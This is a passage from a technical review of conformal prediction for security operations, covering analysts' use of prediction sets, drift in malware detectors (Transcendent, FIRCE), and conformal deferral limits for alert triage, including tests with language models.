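The argument for probabilities holds only if people use them well. Someone who treats 90% as certain will ignore the remaining 10%. Hullman and colleagues suggest that a prediction set could make that person consider the alternative by naming it. In the ContextBuddy study, for example, the classifier rated one false alarm almost as likely to be background traffic as password guessing, but nobody who saw all the features recognised it as a false alarm. A conformal set that included password guessing would almost certainly have included background traffic too.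 However, participants had already seen evidence for each class, so naming the alternative might not have been enough.

People can also easily read set size as a sign of difficulty. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, even people without help did worse on items with larger sets, so an analyst could use set size to decide where to spend more time. Hullman and colleagues think this may be useful even when the coverage guarantee doesn't hold exactly.

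But set size reflects what the model finds difficult, and people may find different images difficult. Among the hard distorted images, people without help were right on 52% of those with larger sets and only 24% of those with smaller ones. An analyst who spent more time on images with larger sets would have spent less on the images people were more likely to get wrong.

### From photographs to security alerts

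No published experiment seems to have given conformal sets to security analysts and measured their decisions. The existing results come mostly from untrained people who chose among 10 to 1,000 labels. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants could learn how far to trust the sets because they saw the correct answer after every decision, feedback that SOC analysts rarely get.

Many security detectors have only two labels. A prediction set with both labels doesn't help the analyst decide, and a set with one label leaves her no choice if she must choose from the set. Sets may be more useful later in an investigation, when she has to decide which of several kinds of attack or harmless activity caused the alert.

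Cresswell and colleagues balanced their data so that every label was equally common, but threats may make up 0.1% of the events a detector examines. At that rate, a system that removed "threat" from every set would satisfy a 1% limit on average harm, just as it can meet a target for marginal coverage. The definition of harm also gives a missed intrusion the same weight as a newsletter wrongly marked as phishing.

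A SOC could instead set a separate limit for true threats, but it would need past threats that analysts had judged without help. For a 5% limit, the rule requires at least 19 such threats, and with exactly 19, the sets could not leave out "threat" for any threat that the analysts had recognised. Analysts may also start ignoring sets that contain "threat" if nearly all of these alerts turn out to be harmless, much as baggage screeners dismiss alarms that are usually false.

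Attackers are harder to plan for than blur or snow because they can choose changes that exploit the detector. An attacker would want a malicious file to receive the set {benign}, and sets with one label had the strongest effect on people in the trial. An attacker could also send many harmless events that get both labels to use up the analysts' time.

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a person may be the most robust defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, because by definition these don't fool people. This argument is reasonable for a photograph with changes too small to see, but less reassuring for a phishing email, which an attacker writes to deceive a person.

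## Malware detectors that age: what changing data does to the guarantee

The blurred and snowy photographs in the image-labelling experiment were unlike the calibration images, but their prediction sets grew and usually still contained the true label. The sets may not grow for malware. If the detector scores a new malicious app much as it would ordinary software, the prediction set can be {benign}, which is wrong and shows no uncertainty.

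This can happen quickly with Android apps. Criminals release new malware families (groups of malicious programs that share code or behaviour) and rework old ones to avoid detection. Legitimate apps change too, and what counts as suspicious depends on the app. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of access to a phone's contacts, which is odd for a torch app but normal for a messaging app.

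*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a study of an Android malware detector trained on one year of data. Six months later, its F1 score had dropped from 0.99 to 0.76. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags), so it is high only if both are.

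### How coverage falls without a sign

Suppose a detector's prediction sets have 95% coverage for malware at the time of calibration. A year later, 80% of malicious apps still resemble the calibration data and keep that coverage. The other 20% belong to a new family, and only 30% of their sets contain "malware". Coverage for malware is then

$$0.80\times 0.95+0.20\times 0.30=0.82.$$

The threshold is still the one computed a year ago, and the screen still shows a 95% guarantee. But of every 100 malicious apps, 18 now get a prediction set without "malware", and 14 of those 18 belong to the new family.

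The problem is even harder to see in overall coverage. If 10% of all apps are malicious, the new family makes up only 2% of the total. With 95% coverage for everything else, overall coverage falls to 93.7%, and a spot check of 500 random apps would probably not reveal the difference.

The fall does have a limit, which depends on the total variation distance between the old and new data. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations assign to any one event. "The set contains the true label" is such an event, so

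$$\text{coverage on new data}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{old},\text{new}).$$

In the example, at least 80% of the new malware is like the old, so the distance is at most 0.20 and coverage can't fall below 75%. This simple bound applies when all the calibration examples come from one population and the new app is independent of them. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that allows each calibration example to come from a different distribution. For independent examples, the general bound is looser because it multiplies the distance by two.

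The bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for quantifying it, because nobody knows in advance how common an unknown family will be. The distance can also be close to 1 for a trivial reason. If every new app targets a version of Android that didn't exist last year, that detail alone separates old apps from new ones, and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. Barber and colleagues show that the bound can use the distance between the nonconformity scores instead, so changes in features that the detector ignores don't affect it. But measuring the scores of the true labels requires labels for the new apps. Nobody can tell beforehand whether coverage will rise or fall, since the new data may be easier or harder for the model.

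### When only the base rate changes

Class-conditional sets keep their guarantee when only the share of malware changes, whereas the marginal coverage of a single threshold can fall. Suppose a detector with a single threshold covers 98% of harmless apps and 68% of malware. When 10% of apps are malicious, its marginal coverage is 95%. If that share rises to 30%, marginal coverage falls to 89%, even though the harmless apps and the malware look the same as before.

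With a separate threshold for each class, coverage is 95% among harmless apps and 95% among malware, so it is 95% for any mixture of the two. The malware threshold comes only from the malware in the calibration data, so it doesn't depend on what share of apps are malware.

This protection depends on new malware looking like the calibration malware. The new family in the first example breaks that condition, which is why coverage for malware fell to 82% even though the calculation concerned that class alone. Class-conditional coverage can also fall when the mix of old families changes, for example if a family that the detector handles badly grows from 5% of malware to 40%.

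Security researchers usually call all of these changes concept drift. Barbero and colleagues do the same because it is very hard in practice to work out how much of a detector's error comes from each change.

### Giving relevant calibration examples more weight

If next year's apps differ from the calibration apps in a known way, one remedy is to count the calibration apps that resemble them more heavily. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each example a weight $w(x)$, which is how much more common such inputs are in the new data than in the old. The share of the total weight that belongs to calibration example $i$ is

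$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j)+w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new item. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$.

Suppose 20 of 100 calibration apps use Android's accessibility service, which lets one app read and control others, and half of all new apps use it. Each of those 20 apps gets a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and each of the other 80 gets $0.5/0.8=0.625$. A new app that uses the service adds another 2.5, so the total weight is 102.5. At a 10% error rate, up to 10.25 of that weight may lie above the threshold. The procedure counts the new app's 2.5 as above it, and the remaining 7.75 is enough for three calibration apps that use the service. If the apps with the highest scores all use it, weighting moves the threshold from the 91st smallest score to the 97th, and the prediction sets get larger.

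Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals instead of sets of labels. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test data. Resampling the test data to create a shift lowered coverage to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

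They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This method needs no labels for the new data, so it suits a SOC that waits weeks for the results of investigations. But the wing data had five features, while malware detectors can have thousands, which makes the weights much harder to estimate. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a common formula, the 100 apps in the example count as only 64 equally weighted ones.

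The method has two further requirements that malware can easily violate. First, everything in the new data must have had some chance of appearing in the old data, since no weight can make up for a kind of app that is entirely missing. Second, an app with given features must be as likely to be malicious as before. A new malware family that looks harmless in the features the detector records violates the second requirement, because apps with those features are now more likely to be malicious.

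Attackers who adapt to the detector cause another problem. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method assumes that the distribution of new data is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the calibration data. A criminal who tests files against the detector until one gets through violates this assumption, because the new files now depend on how the detector was built. Researchers have extended the method to some cases of this kind, but Barber and colleagues describe one such extension as being for new data whose distribution the statistician controls, and a defender doesn't control what attackers send.

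### Favouring recent examples

Barber and colleagues propose weights that the user fixes in advance, without estimating how the data have changed. For instance, each example could count slightly less than the next more recent one. Suppose 500 calibration apps are old, at a distance of 0.20 from today's apps, and 500 are recent, at a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the general bound allows coverage to fall by up to 22 percentage points. If each old app counts only a tenth as much as a recent one, the allowed fall shrinks to about 7 points.

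If the data turn out to be exchangeable, these fixed weights do not reduce coverage, but they make the threshold depend on fewer examples, which often leads to larger sets. If every past example had a weight of zero, every set would contain every label. In a test on Australian electricity data, the weighted method kept coverage near 90% during a long period when ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it.

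The most recent malware examples have no labels yet. If labels take three months, the newest usable app is three months old, and no choice of weights can correct for changes since then. Weights also help little when a new malware family appears suddenly, because every past example is equally out of date.

Most available labels are for items the detector flagged, so even recent calibration data contains little of the malware that the detector cleared.

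### Adjusting the error rate after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold respond to mistakes. The system keeps a working error rate $\alpha_t$ and updates it after each item:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't. Take a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02. After a miss, the working rate falls from 0.10 to

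$$0.10+0.02\times(0.10-1)=0.082.$$

After a miss, with 99 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 92nd, so the next set may be larger. After a correct set, the working error rate rises by 0.002. Nine correct sets therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run error rate near one in ten.

This works without exchangeability. If the system includes every label whenever the working rate drops to zero or below, adding up the updates shows that at most 105 of the first 1,000 sets can be wrong, however the data change. This limit applies only to the total, so all 105 errors could fall on the new malware family. A separate working rate for threats would limit these errors, but the system would update it only when somebody confirmed a threat.

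The method also needs the true label soon after each prediction set. While a SOC waits for the result of an investigation, the working rate does not change, and coverage for a new malware family stays low.

Unexamined items do more damage than late labels. If analysts close every {benign} item without looking, missed threats are never recorded as errors. A system that counts each closed item as correct will raise its working rate by 0.002 with each one. Its prediction sets then shrink, more threats receive the set {benign}, and nobody examines those either. Having analysts examine a random sample of the closed items would break this loop if the system used only that sample for its updates.

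An attacker might exploit the same rule by submitting a hundred harmless files that the detector classifies easily. If the system received a label for each, the working rate would rise from 10% to 30%, and the prediction sets would be smaller when the real attack arrived.

A detector also cannot safely supply the missing labels itself. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself with its own predictions. It stayed fairly stable for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months, as it trained on its wrong predictions and then made more of them.

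### Transcend and Transcendent: rejecting what doesn't fit

All three remedies try to restore coverage. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead treats a breakdown of exchangeability as a warning. If an app fits its predicted class much worse than past members of that class did, the system withholds the verdict and sends the app to a person or for further tests. Barbero and colleagues developed the idea into a faster system called Transcendent.

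The measure of fit is a conformal p-value. For a new app with predicted class $\hat y$ and nonconformity score $s_*$, it is the share of past examples of that class that fit at least as badly:

$$p=\frac{\#\{i: y_i=\hat y,\ s_i\ge s_*\}}{\#\{i: y_i=\hat y\}}.$$

If the detector calls an app malware and only six of 200 malicious calibration apps score at least as high, the p-value is 0.03. Prediction sets contain the same information. Apart from a small correction for the new item, a set includes every label whose p-value is above the chosen error rate, so an app with low p-values for both labels gets an empty set.

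The simplest version of Transcendent works as follows.

1. Train the detector on one part of the labelled apps and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Compute a p-value for the detector's prediction on each calibration app.
3. Try many random pairs of thresholds, one for each predicted class. Keep the pair that gives the highest F1 on the accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of all apps.
4. For a new app, accept the detector's verdict if its p-value reaches the threshold for the predicted class. Otherwise, reject the verdict.

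A second version divides the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each calibrated on the part it didn't see. It accepts a verdict by majority vote. A third pools the p-values from ten such parts and uses one model trained on all the data. The original Transcend trained a new model for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data, compared with 11.5 hours for the simplest version.

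### Four years of Android apps

The main test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained and calibrated the detector on apps from 2014, then tested it on apps from each month of the next four years. A random split would have let the detector learn from future malware. The 2017 test of Transcend had simulated drift by joining two datasets, which differed so much that drifting apps were easier to recognise than they would be in practice.

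The detector was Drebin, a linear model that records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and components. The table shows F1 scores summarised over the 48 test months.

| | Single split | Ten parts, pooled | Ten parts, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps, no rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Accepted apps | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Rejected apps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
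| Accepted apps, using the model's probabilities instead of p-values | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The paper reports that without rejection, the detector became worse than random within a year. With the first two versions of Transcendent, F1 on the accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years. The system also rejected more malware in months when the unaided detector did worse, as a drift alarm should.

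The second row leaves out the hardest apps, so it isn't directly comparable with the first. Any system can improve its score on the apps it accepts by accepting fewer of them. When the researchers required all ten models to agree, the system eventually rejected every app.

Barbero and colleagues also conclude from the zeros in the third row that every rejected app would have been misclassified, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the detector correctly cleared. The zeros show only that the detector had recognised none of the rejected malware. The rejected apps could still include many harmless ones that it had classified correctly, and checking those would waste an analyst's time.

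Part of the p-values' advantage over the model's own probabilities may come from how well the search chose the thresholds, rather than from extra information in the p-values. Within one predicted class, p-values rank apps in the same order as nonconformity scores. If the probabilities also rank them in that order, a suitable probability threshold for each class would reject exactly the same apps.

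Transcendent also worked on Windows programs and PDF files. When a burst of unfamiliar malware appeared in the sixth month of a set of Windows programs from 2017, its rejection rate rose, but it didn't reject more correct verdicts. In a set of PDF files that changed little over time, it raised F1 on the accepted files to 1.0 while rejecting few correct verdicts.

### Who examines the rejected apps

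Transcendent rejected an average of 26 apps a day, and the number rose each year. The paper compares this workload with an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. But the dataset contains only about 142 apps per day, so the system rejected nearly one in five. Alharbi and Syed plan to use a collection with 45,000 Windows files a week. At the same rate, analysts would receive about 1,200 rejected files a day, 15 times the estimated capacity of 80.

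A company could tune the thresholds to reject less. In one variant, the researchers minimised rejections while requiring an F1 of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. Rejections stayed below 10%, but the system accepted more wrong verdicts as the malware changed. The 15% limit in the main test also applied only to the calibration data, so a company can't rely on either setting to cap the workload later. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the detector needs retraining, which requires new labels.

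Rejected apps are probably harder than average for people to classify too. The detector withholds its verdict on these apps, so the analyst cannot over-rely on it. She may still over-rely on the accepted verdicts, especially if she knows the system has already removed the doubtful ones. The experiments used only recorded data, so they measured neither effect.

### Why a rejection rule is not a coverage guarantee

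If the data were exchangeable, a low p-value would be rare for the true label. With a threshold of 0.10, the system would reject about 10% of apps when it considered their correct class. This limits needless rejections but doesn't show how many accepted verdicts are wrong, which an analyst would want to know.

Transcendent sets its thresholds to the values that gave the best F1 on past apps, not by the conformal rule, and nothing ensures that those values will work as well on future apps. The method is meant for data that are not exchangeable, so even the limit on needless rejections may fail when it is most needed.

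The alarm can also miss drift. For a linear detector, Barbero and colleagues suggest scoring nonconformity by distance from the boundary between the two classes, so that apps near the boundary count as the worst fits. A new kind of malware that falls far on the benign side would have a high p-value for "benign", and the system would accept that verdict.

An earlier method, tested against Transcendent, keeps closer to conformal theory. It tries to accept as many verdicts as possible while holding the expected number of errors to a limit. On the Android apps, its F1 scores were similar for accepted apps, rejected apps and all apps, so it failed to separate good verdicts from bad ones. It did much better on the PDF files. The formal error limit was therefore of little use on data that had changed. Transcendent's tuned thresholds worked for a time, but they had no formal guarantee.

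### FIRCE: a shortcut in the calibration

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to network traffic. The system processes records of network connections in batches, computes p-values for the predictions, and retrains the model when too many connections fit badly. It uses smaller batches when drift is frequent and larger ones when traffic is stable.

The new evaluator, Approx-CCE, is meant to match the version that uses ten models and a majority vote, but with much less computation. According to the published algorithm, it first trains one model on all the data. It then divides the same data into parts, scores each part with the model, and sets its thresholds from those scores. The model has therefore already learned from every example used for calibration.

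Calibrating on the training examples breaks the rank argument even if the traffic never changes. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so a new connection tends to rank too high among the calibration scores. Suppose 90% of the training connections score below 0.02, but only 75% of new connections of the same kind do. A threshold of 0.02, meant to reject 10% of ordinary traffic, would reject 25% of it.

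Dividing the data into parts does not prevent this. One model scores every part and the algorithm pools the results, so the thresholds would be the same if the data were not divided. In a true cross-conformal method, each part is scored by a model that was not trained on it. Barrett and colleagues state that their version preserves the statistical structure of that method, but it leaves out this separate scoring, which is needed to make the scores comparable.

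The error may be small in practice if the model fits its training data only slightly better than new data. The paper reports neither coverage nor rejection rates, so its results can't show whether this is the case. Bellotti and Zhao recommend testing coverage even where theory guarantees it, because a mistake in how the software handles the data can void the guarantee. A test on new but unchanged traffic would have shown how much the shortcut matters.

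The main experiment was also too easy to show whether the drift alarm helps, because the change in traffic hardly affected the classifier. The researchers recorded traffic from ten internet-connected household devices and launched attacks that flood a device with requests. The later recordings added one new kind of flood. Approx-CCE reached an F1 of 0.9999 and took 14% less time than the version it approximates. But the evaluator with a single calibration split also reached 0.9999 without ever triggering retraining.

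FIRCE can raise an alarm before labels arrive, which is an advantage of p-values. It then retrains on recent labelled traffic. The researchers could label their laboratory traffic because they knew when they had launched each attack, but a SOC would have to investigate before it could label its own.

### Explaining what has changed

A rejection shows the analyst that an app doesn't fit, but not in what respect. Ordinary feature attributions don't show this either. For example, SHAP values might show that an app's malware score comes mostly from its permission to send text messages, while the app is unusual because it uses the accessibility service. From the second fact, she would know where to start looking for new behaviour.

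CADE, a system from 2021, addresses this need. It first learns to represent files so that members of the same class lie close together, which makes it easier to spot a file that is far from every known class. It then identifies the features that make the file different. Barbero and colleagues consider CADE compatible with their approach because its distances could serve as better nonconformity scores. These scores might help with the malware that lands far on the harmless side of a linear boundary, as long as the features show some difference.

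Low-level features can be as hard to interpret in explanations of drift as in other explanations. Alharbi and Syed describe Dream, a 2025 system that explains changes in Android malware in terms of behaviours. They also describe how Guldemir and colleagues attributed drift in Windows malware to individual features and separately compared what the drifting and familiar files could do. The two groups' behaviour differed more clearly in some malware families than in others. A file can therefore be new to the detector without doing anything new, for example because its author packaged old code differently.

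Alharbi and Syed propose to put several of these aids into one record for investigators who must choose which Windows files to examine first. Each record would contain a calibrated probability that the file is malicious, the features behind it, and a drift flag based on Transcendent's method. It would also contain a score for how well the highlighted features agree with the file's documented behaviours. If $M$ is the set of attack techniques that the features suggest and $R$ is the set listed for the file in the dataset, the score is

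$$C=\frac{2\,|M\cap R|}{|M|+|R|}.$$

If the features suggest three techniques, the dataset lists four, and two appear in both, the score is $4/7$, or about 0.57. A high score makes an explanation plausible, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that the verdict is correct, and the listed techniques come from automated tools that can be wrong.

In this design, the attribution explains why the file got its malware score, but nothing explains the drift flag. An investigator would learn that the score may be unreliable, but not what is unfamiliar about the file. The flag also does not affect the order of the queue, so a new kind of malware with a low score would stay near the bottom of 45,000 files, where probably nobody would see its flag.

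So far, the paper contains a careful plan for testing the system but no results. The plan is to fix the main settings in advance, train on 52 weeks of files and test on the following 12. Because half of the files in the original test set are malicious, the plan is also to repeat some measurements with about one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones. The tests would measure how many weeks after a drop in performance the drift alarm goes off, and compare that delay with how long labels take to reveal the drop.

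Twelve weeks may be too short for this comparison. The dataset's creators found that their own detectors withstood several weeks of change, so there may be no drop to detect. In that case, Alharbi and Syed would turn to an older dataset. They would ask experts to rate the records only if they received ethics approval. The ratings would show whether experts like the drift flag, but not whether it helps them find malware the detector missed.

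## Deciding which intrusion alerts a person sees

Transcendent selects which verdicts an analyst checks, but puts no limit on the errors among the verdicts she doesn't see. Such a limit matters most when a system closes alerts by itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a paper on alert triage by language models, addresses the risk with a prompt. The prompt includes warnings that an alert closed as a false positive may get no further human review, and that finding no related suspicious events isn't enough reason to close an alert. These warnings are sensible, but a SOC can't use them to work out how many threats the model will close. Conformal methods can quantify that risk, using calibration data to decide which alerts the system handles alone and which go to a person.

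### Two thresholds and two limits

*Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage*, a July 2026 preprint, describes a triage system for any detector that gives alerts a threat score. The system automatically escalates alerts with high scores, closes those with low scores, and defers the rest to an analyst. The security operations center (SOC) sets the maximum share of benign alerts that the system may escalate ($\alpha$) and the maximum share of threats that it may close ($\beta$).

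Each limit has its own threshold, calculated from past alerts of one class. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, give the formulas for a similar rule. With $n_T$ past threats and $n_B$ past benign alerts,

$$t_T=\text{the } k\text{th lowest threat score},\quad k=\lfloor \beta(n_T+1)\rfloor,$$
$$t_B=\text{the } m\text{th highest benign score},\quad m=\lfloor \alpha(n_B+1)\rfloor,$$

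where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose a SOC has 99 past threats and 199 past benign alerts, and sets both limits at 5%. Then $k=5$ and $m=10$. If the five lowest threat scores are 0.04, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30, the system may close alerts that score below 0.30. If the tenth highest benign score is 0.80, it may escalate alerts that score above 0.80. It closes an alert at 0.12, escalates one at 0.93 and defers one at 0.55.

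A new threat that is exchangeable with the 99 old ones has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.30, by the rank argument behind prediction sets. A new benign alert likewise has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.80.

The thresholds can cross when a detector separates the classes well. Suppose the tenth highest benign score is only 0.20 and the fifth lowest threat score is 0.60. An alert at 0.40 scores higher than nearly all past benign alerts and lower than nearly all past threats, so its prediction set is empty, and Kisielewicz and colleagues defer it. The system closes only alerts at or below 0.20, so only the limit on benign alerts affects what it closes.

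A stricter limit requires more past threats. With $\beta$ at 1%, the SOC needs at least 99 before $k$ reaches 1, and with fewer the system can't close anything automatically. The Illinois SOC had only 11 successful attacks that overlapped with its alert records from 2018 to 2022, so a SOC that counted only successful attacks as threats might wait decades. Even with 99, the threshold is just the lowest score, and about one in seven such calibration sets would produce a system that closes more than 2% of threats.

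### Conformal risk control

These limits are a simple case of conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction that Angelopoulos, Bates and others published in 2024. Instead of asking whether a set contains the true label, the user defines a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. With $n$ calibration examples and an average calibration loss of $\hat R(\lambda)$ at threshold $\lambda$, the method takes the least cautious threshold for which

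$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le \text{limit}.$$

Adding 1 counts the new example as having the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for each threat closed and 0 otherwise, then with 99 threats in the calibration data and a 5% limit, up to four can be closed, since $(4+1)/100=0.05$. This gives the same threshold as before, 0.30, which has four past threats below it.

The loss can also reflect how much harm a miss does. A SOC could count a closed intrusion on an administrator's account as 1 and a closed port scan as 0.1. The limit would then apply to average harm instead of the number of missed threats, which addresses the earlier objection that a missed intrusion and a minor error shouldn't count equally. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the guarantee is less meaningful if they reflect harm poorly.

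### What a 1% limit lets through

The preprint reports a test of the dual-threshold design on a software agent that investigates alerts in a simulated SOC. With both limits at 1%, the system decided 73.7% of alerts automatically. It escalated 0.99% of benign alerts and closed 1.01% of threats. It deferred the hardest alerts, about 26% of the total, and about 49% of these were threats.

The 1.01% error rate is consistent with the 1% limit, which holds only on average. These results pool the decisions of ten trained versions of the agent on two datasets. A SOC would run one version, whose error rate could be further from 1% than the pooled rate is.

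The same 1% limit can allow very different numbers of missed threats. According to *CORTEX*, a paper on triage by cooperating language-model agents, a SOC receives tens of thousands of alerts a day. The table assumes 20,000 alerts a day and a system that reaches both of its 1% limits.

| Threats among alerts | Threats a day | Threats closed unseen a year | Benign alerts escalated a day |
|---|---|---|---|
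| 1% | 200 | 730 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 73 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 7 | 200 |

In the last row, the system escalates about 200 benign alerts a day and at most two threats, so at least 99% of its automatic escalations are false. When threats are this rare, the limit on benign alerts has to be far below 1% before people can act on an escalation without checking it.

An intrusion may set off many alerts, so closing one doesn't always mean missing the intrusion. But alerts from the same intrusion often look alike and get similar scores, as with the compromised server in Illinois, so a system that closed one would probably close most of the others. The misses in the table could therefore come in bursts, with long periods between them in which the system seems to work perfectly.

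### Moving to another network

The preprint's second experiment used four classifiers trained on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic, and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later collection from a different network. The researchers recalibrated the thresholds on labelled traffic from the new network but did not change the classifiers. For the classifiers that handled the change worst, the system deferred 79–99% of the traffic.

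This failure is visible to the analysts. Suppose the example detector moves to a network where it can hardly tell threats from benign traffic. After recalibration, the fifth lowest threat score might be 0.03 and the tenth highest benign score 0.97. Nearly every alert would fall between them, and the analysts would notice at once that the system had stopped helping. With the old thresholds, the system could have closed far more than 5% of threats without any sign of a problem, as with the ageing malware detectors.

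The difference depends entirely on the new labels, which the experiment had because they came with the collection. A SOC that installs a detector on a new network has to find and confirm the threats there first. Until then, it can either use thresholds it can't trust or defer everything, which is safer but removes the reason for having the system.

### A limit that a useless system can meet

A system that defers everything never makes an automatic mistake, so it meets any limit on errors. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, treats this as a general weakness of such guarantees. Let $A$ be the share of alerts the system decides automatically, and $Q$ the share of those decisions that are wrong. The share of all alerts that it decides wrongly is

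$$R=A\times Q.$$

Conformal risk control limits $R$, the share of all alerts that the system decides automatically and gets wrong. If the limit is 5% and the system automates 10% of alerts, up to half of its automatic decisions can be wrong without exceeding the limit, because $0.10\times 0.50=0.05$. If it automates 5% of alerts or less, all of its automatic decisions can be wrong.

Li's remedy is to require a minimum share of automatic decisions as well. If $R$ is at most $\alpha$ and $A$ is at least a floor $\rho$, then

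$$Q\le \frac{\alpha}{\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A-R\ge \rho-\alpha.$$

With a 5% limit and an 80% floor, at most 6.25% of the automatic decisions are wrong, and the system decides at least 75% of all alerts correctly by itself.

To check the floor, the SOC runs the finished system on a fresh sample of alerts, measures the share it decides, and subtracts a margin for chance. The alerts don't need labels. At 90% confidence, the margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,288 alerts and 21 points for 26. The two parts of the guarantee don't combine into a single confidence level, because the error limit is an average over possible calibration sets, while the floor applies to the particular threshold in use.

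Reporting less specific labels can also remove errors from the count. If a system confuses two tools for flooding a server but only has to answer "flooding", its answer counts as correct. Li shows that, for a given classifier, every wrong top answer either becomes an automatic error, is deferred to a person, or is hidden by a broader label. In Li's test, broader labels hid only about two errors per 100,000 alerts, but other sets of labels could hide more.

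### Six language models on known attacks

Li tested the method with six language models on three datasets. The models had to name the technique behind each attack, choosing from four in the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods: flooding, password guessing, exploiting a public-facing application, and scanning. Li removed all benign traffic beforehand, so the results measure how well a system sorts known attacks, not whether it can tell an attack from a false alarm.

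The system names a technique only if the conformal prediction set contains exactly one. If the set contains several techniques or none, the alert goes to an analyst.

Each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset was tested at four error limits between 1% and 20%. In 65 of these 72 tests, the error rate stayed within the limit in all five random splits of the data. The guarantee applies only on average, so the other seven tests don't refute it. At the 5% limit, the system named the right technique for an average of 83.4% of attacks.

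One combination of model and dataset shows why the floor is needed. With Gemma-2 on a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the system automated only 9.9% of attacks and got 36.3% of those wrong, but its overall error rate was 3.6%, within the 5% limit. With a floor of 50%, this combination and one other failed, and the remaining 16 passed. No other single threshold would have let either of the two reach the floor without breaking the error limit, so the SOC would need a better model or a looser limit.

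Li originally reported a classifier that met its limit by automating nothing, but withdrew the example after 20 retrainings failed to reproduce it. This extreme case is therefore still theoretical, although the Gemma-2 result comes fairly close.

A SOC that raises the error limit to reduce its analysts' workload could increase it instead. On average, the system named the right technique for 83.4% of attacks at the 5% limit, but for only 74.5% at the 20% limit. Allowing more errors makes the prediction sets smaller, so more of them are empty, and the system defers those alerts. With one model, Qwen-3 8B, the system made no automatic errors at the 20% limit but deferred 22% of attacks, even though the model's top answer was right 96.7% of the time.

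Some of the evidence is limited. The smallest dataset had only 26 attacks left for testing after calibration. The full ATT&CK catalogue also has more than 600 techniques, many of them harder to tell apart than flooding and password guessing.

Li also moved thresholds from one dataset to another without recalibrating. Errors stayed below 5% in all eight tests, but the share of attacks with a correct automatic answer ranged from 4.3% to 100%. The lowest figure came from a threshold set on a dataset with only two techniques. The low error rates are encouraging because theory doesn't guarantee them, but a SOC without labels couldn't have known in advance that errors would stay low.

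The floor alone would not be enough either for a system that has to separate threats from benign alerts. When threats are rare, a system that closes every alert meets both of Li's conditions, and can meet a target for marginal coverage, while missing every threat. The dual-threshold design prevents this by limiting errors among threats separately. A SOC would need both that limit and a floor on automation.

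### Attack families the system has never seen

Both methods assume that new threats resemble those in the calibration data. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They left out each of seven families of web attack in turn from training, calibration and the setting of every threshold. To keep the detectors from recognising attacks by their surroundings, they inserted the attack text into real browsing requests.

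Their rule allows the system to close 5% of attacks and to treat 1% of benign requests as attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks it closed with each of four detectors. The first two, one that counts short sequences of characters and a small language model called ModernBERT, were trained on the known families. Jev and Clef are commercial models that answer a question about each request and were not trained on this traffic. Path traversal tricks a server into handing over files from outside the folder it should serve, and Log4Shell exploits a flaw in widely used logging software.

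| Detector | Known families | New: path traversal | New: command execution | New: Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 4.7 | 90 | 18 | 80 |
| ModernBERT | 1.2 | 65 | 4 | 43 |
| Clef | 3.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Jev | 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four stayed within the 5% limit on known families. With ModernBERT, the system closed 65% of path traversal attacks when that family was new, 13 times the limit. Deferrals had jumped after recalibration on another network, but here the load of benign requests stayed below 1%, so the people who relied on the system had no warning of the failure.

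The attacks weren't unusually hard to detect. In a related test, the researchers let the system forward the 5% of benign traffic that looked most suspicious, along with any attack that scored as high. ModernBERT forwarded 99.8% of path traversal requests when it had trained on that family, but only 55.4% of the same requests when it hadn't. The result also varied from 50% to 81% over ten training runs on identical data, so a SOC that tested only one run could easily misjudge its detector.

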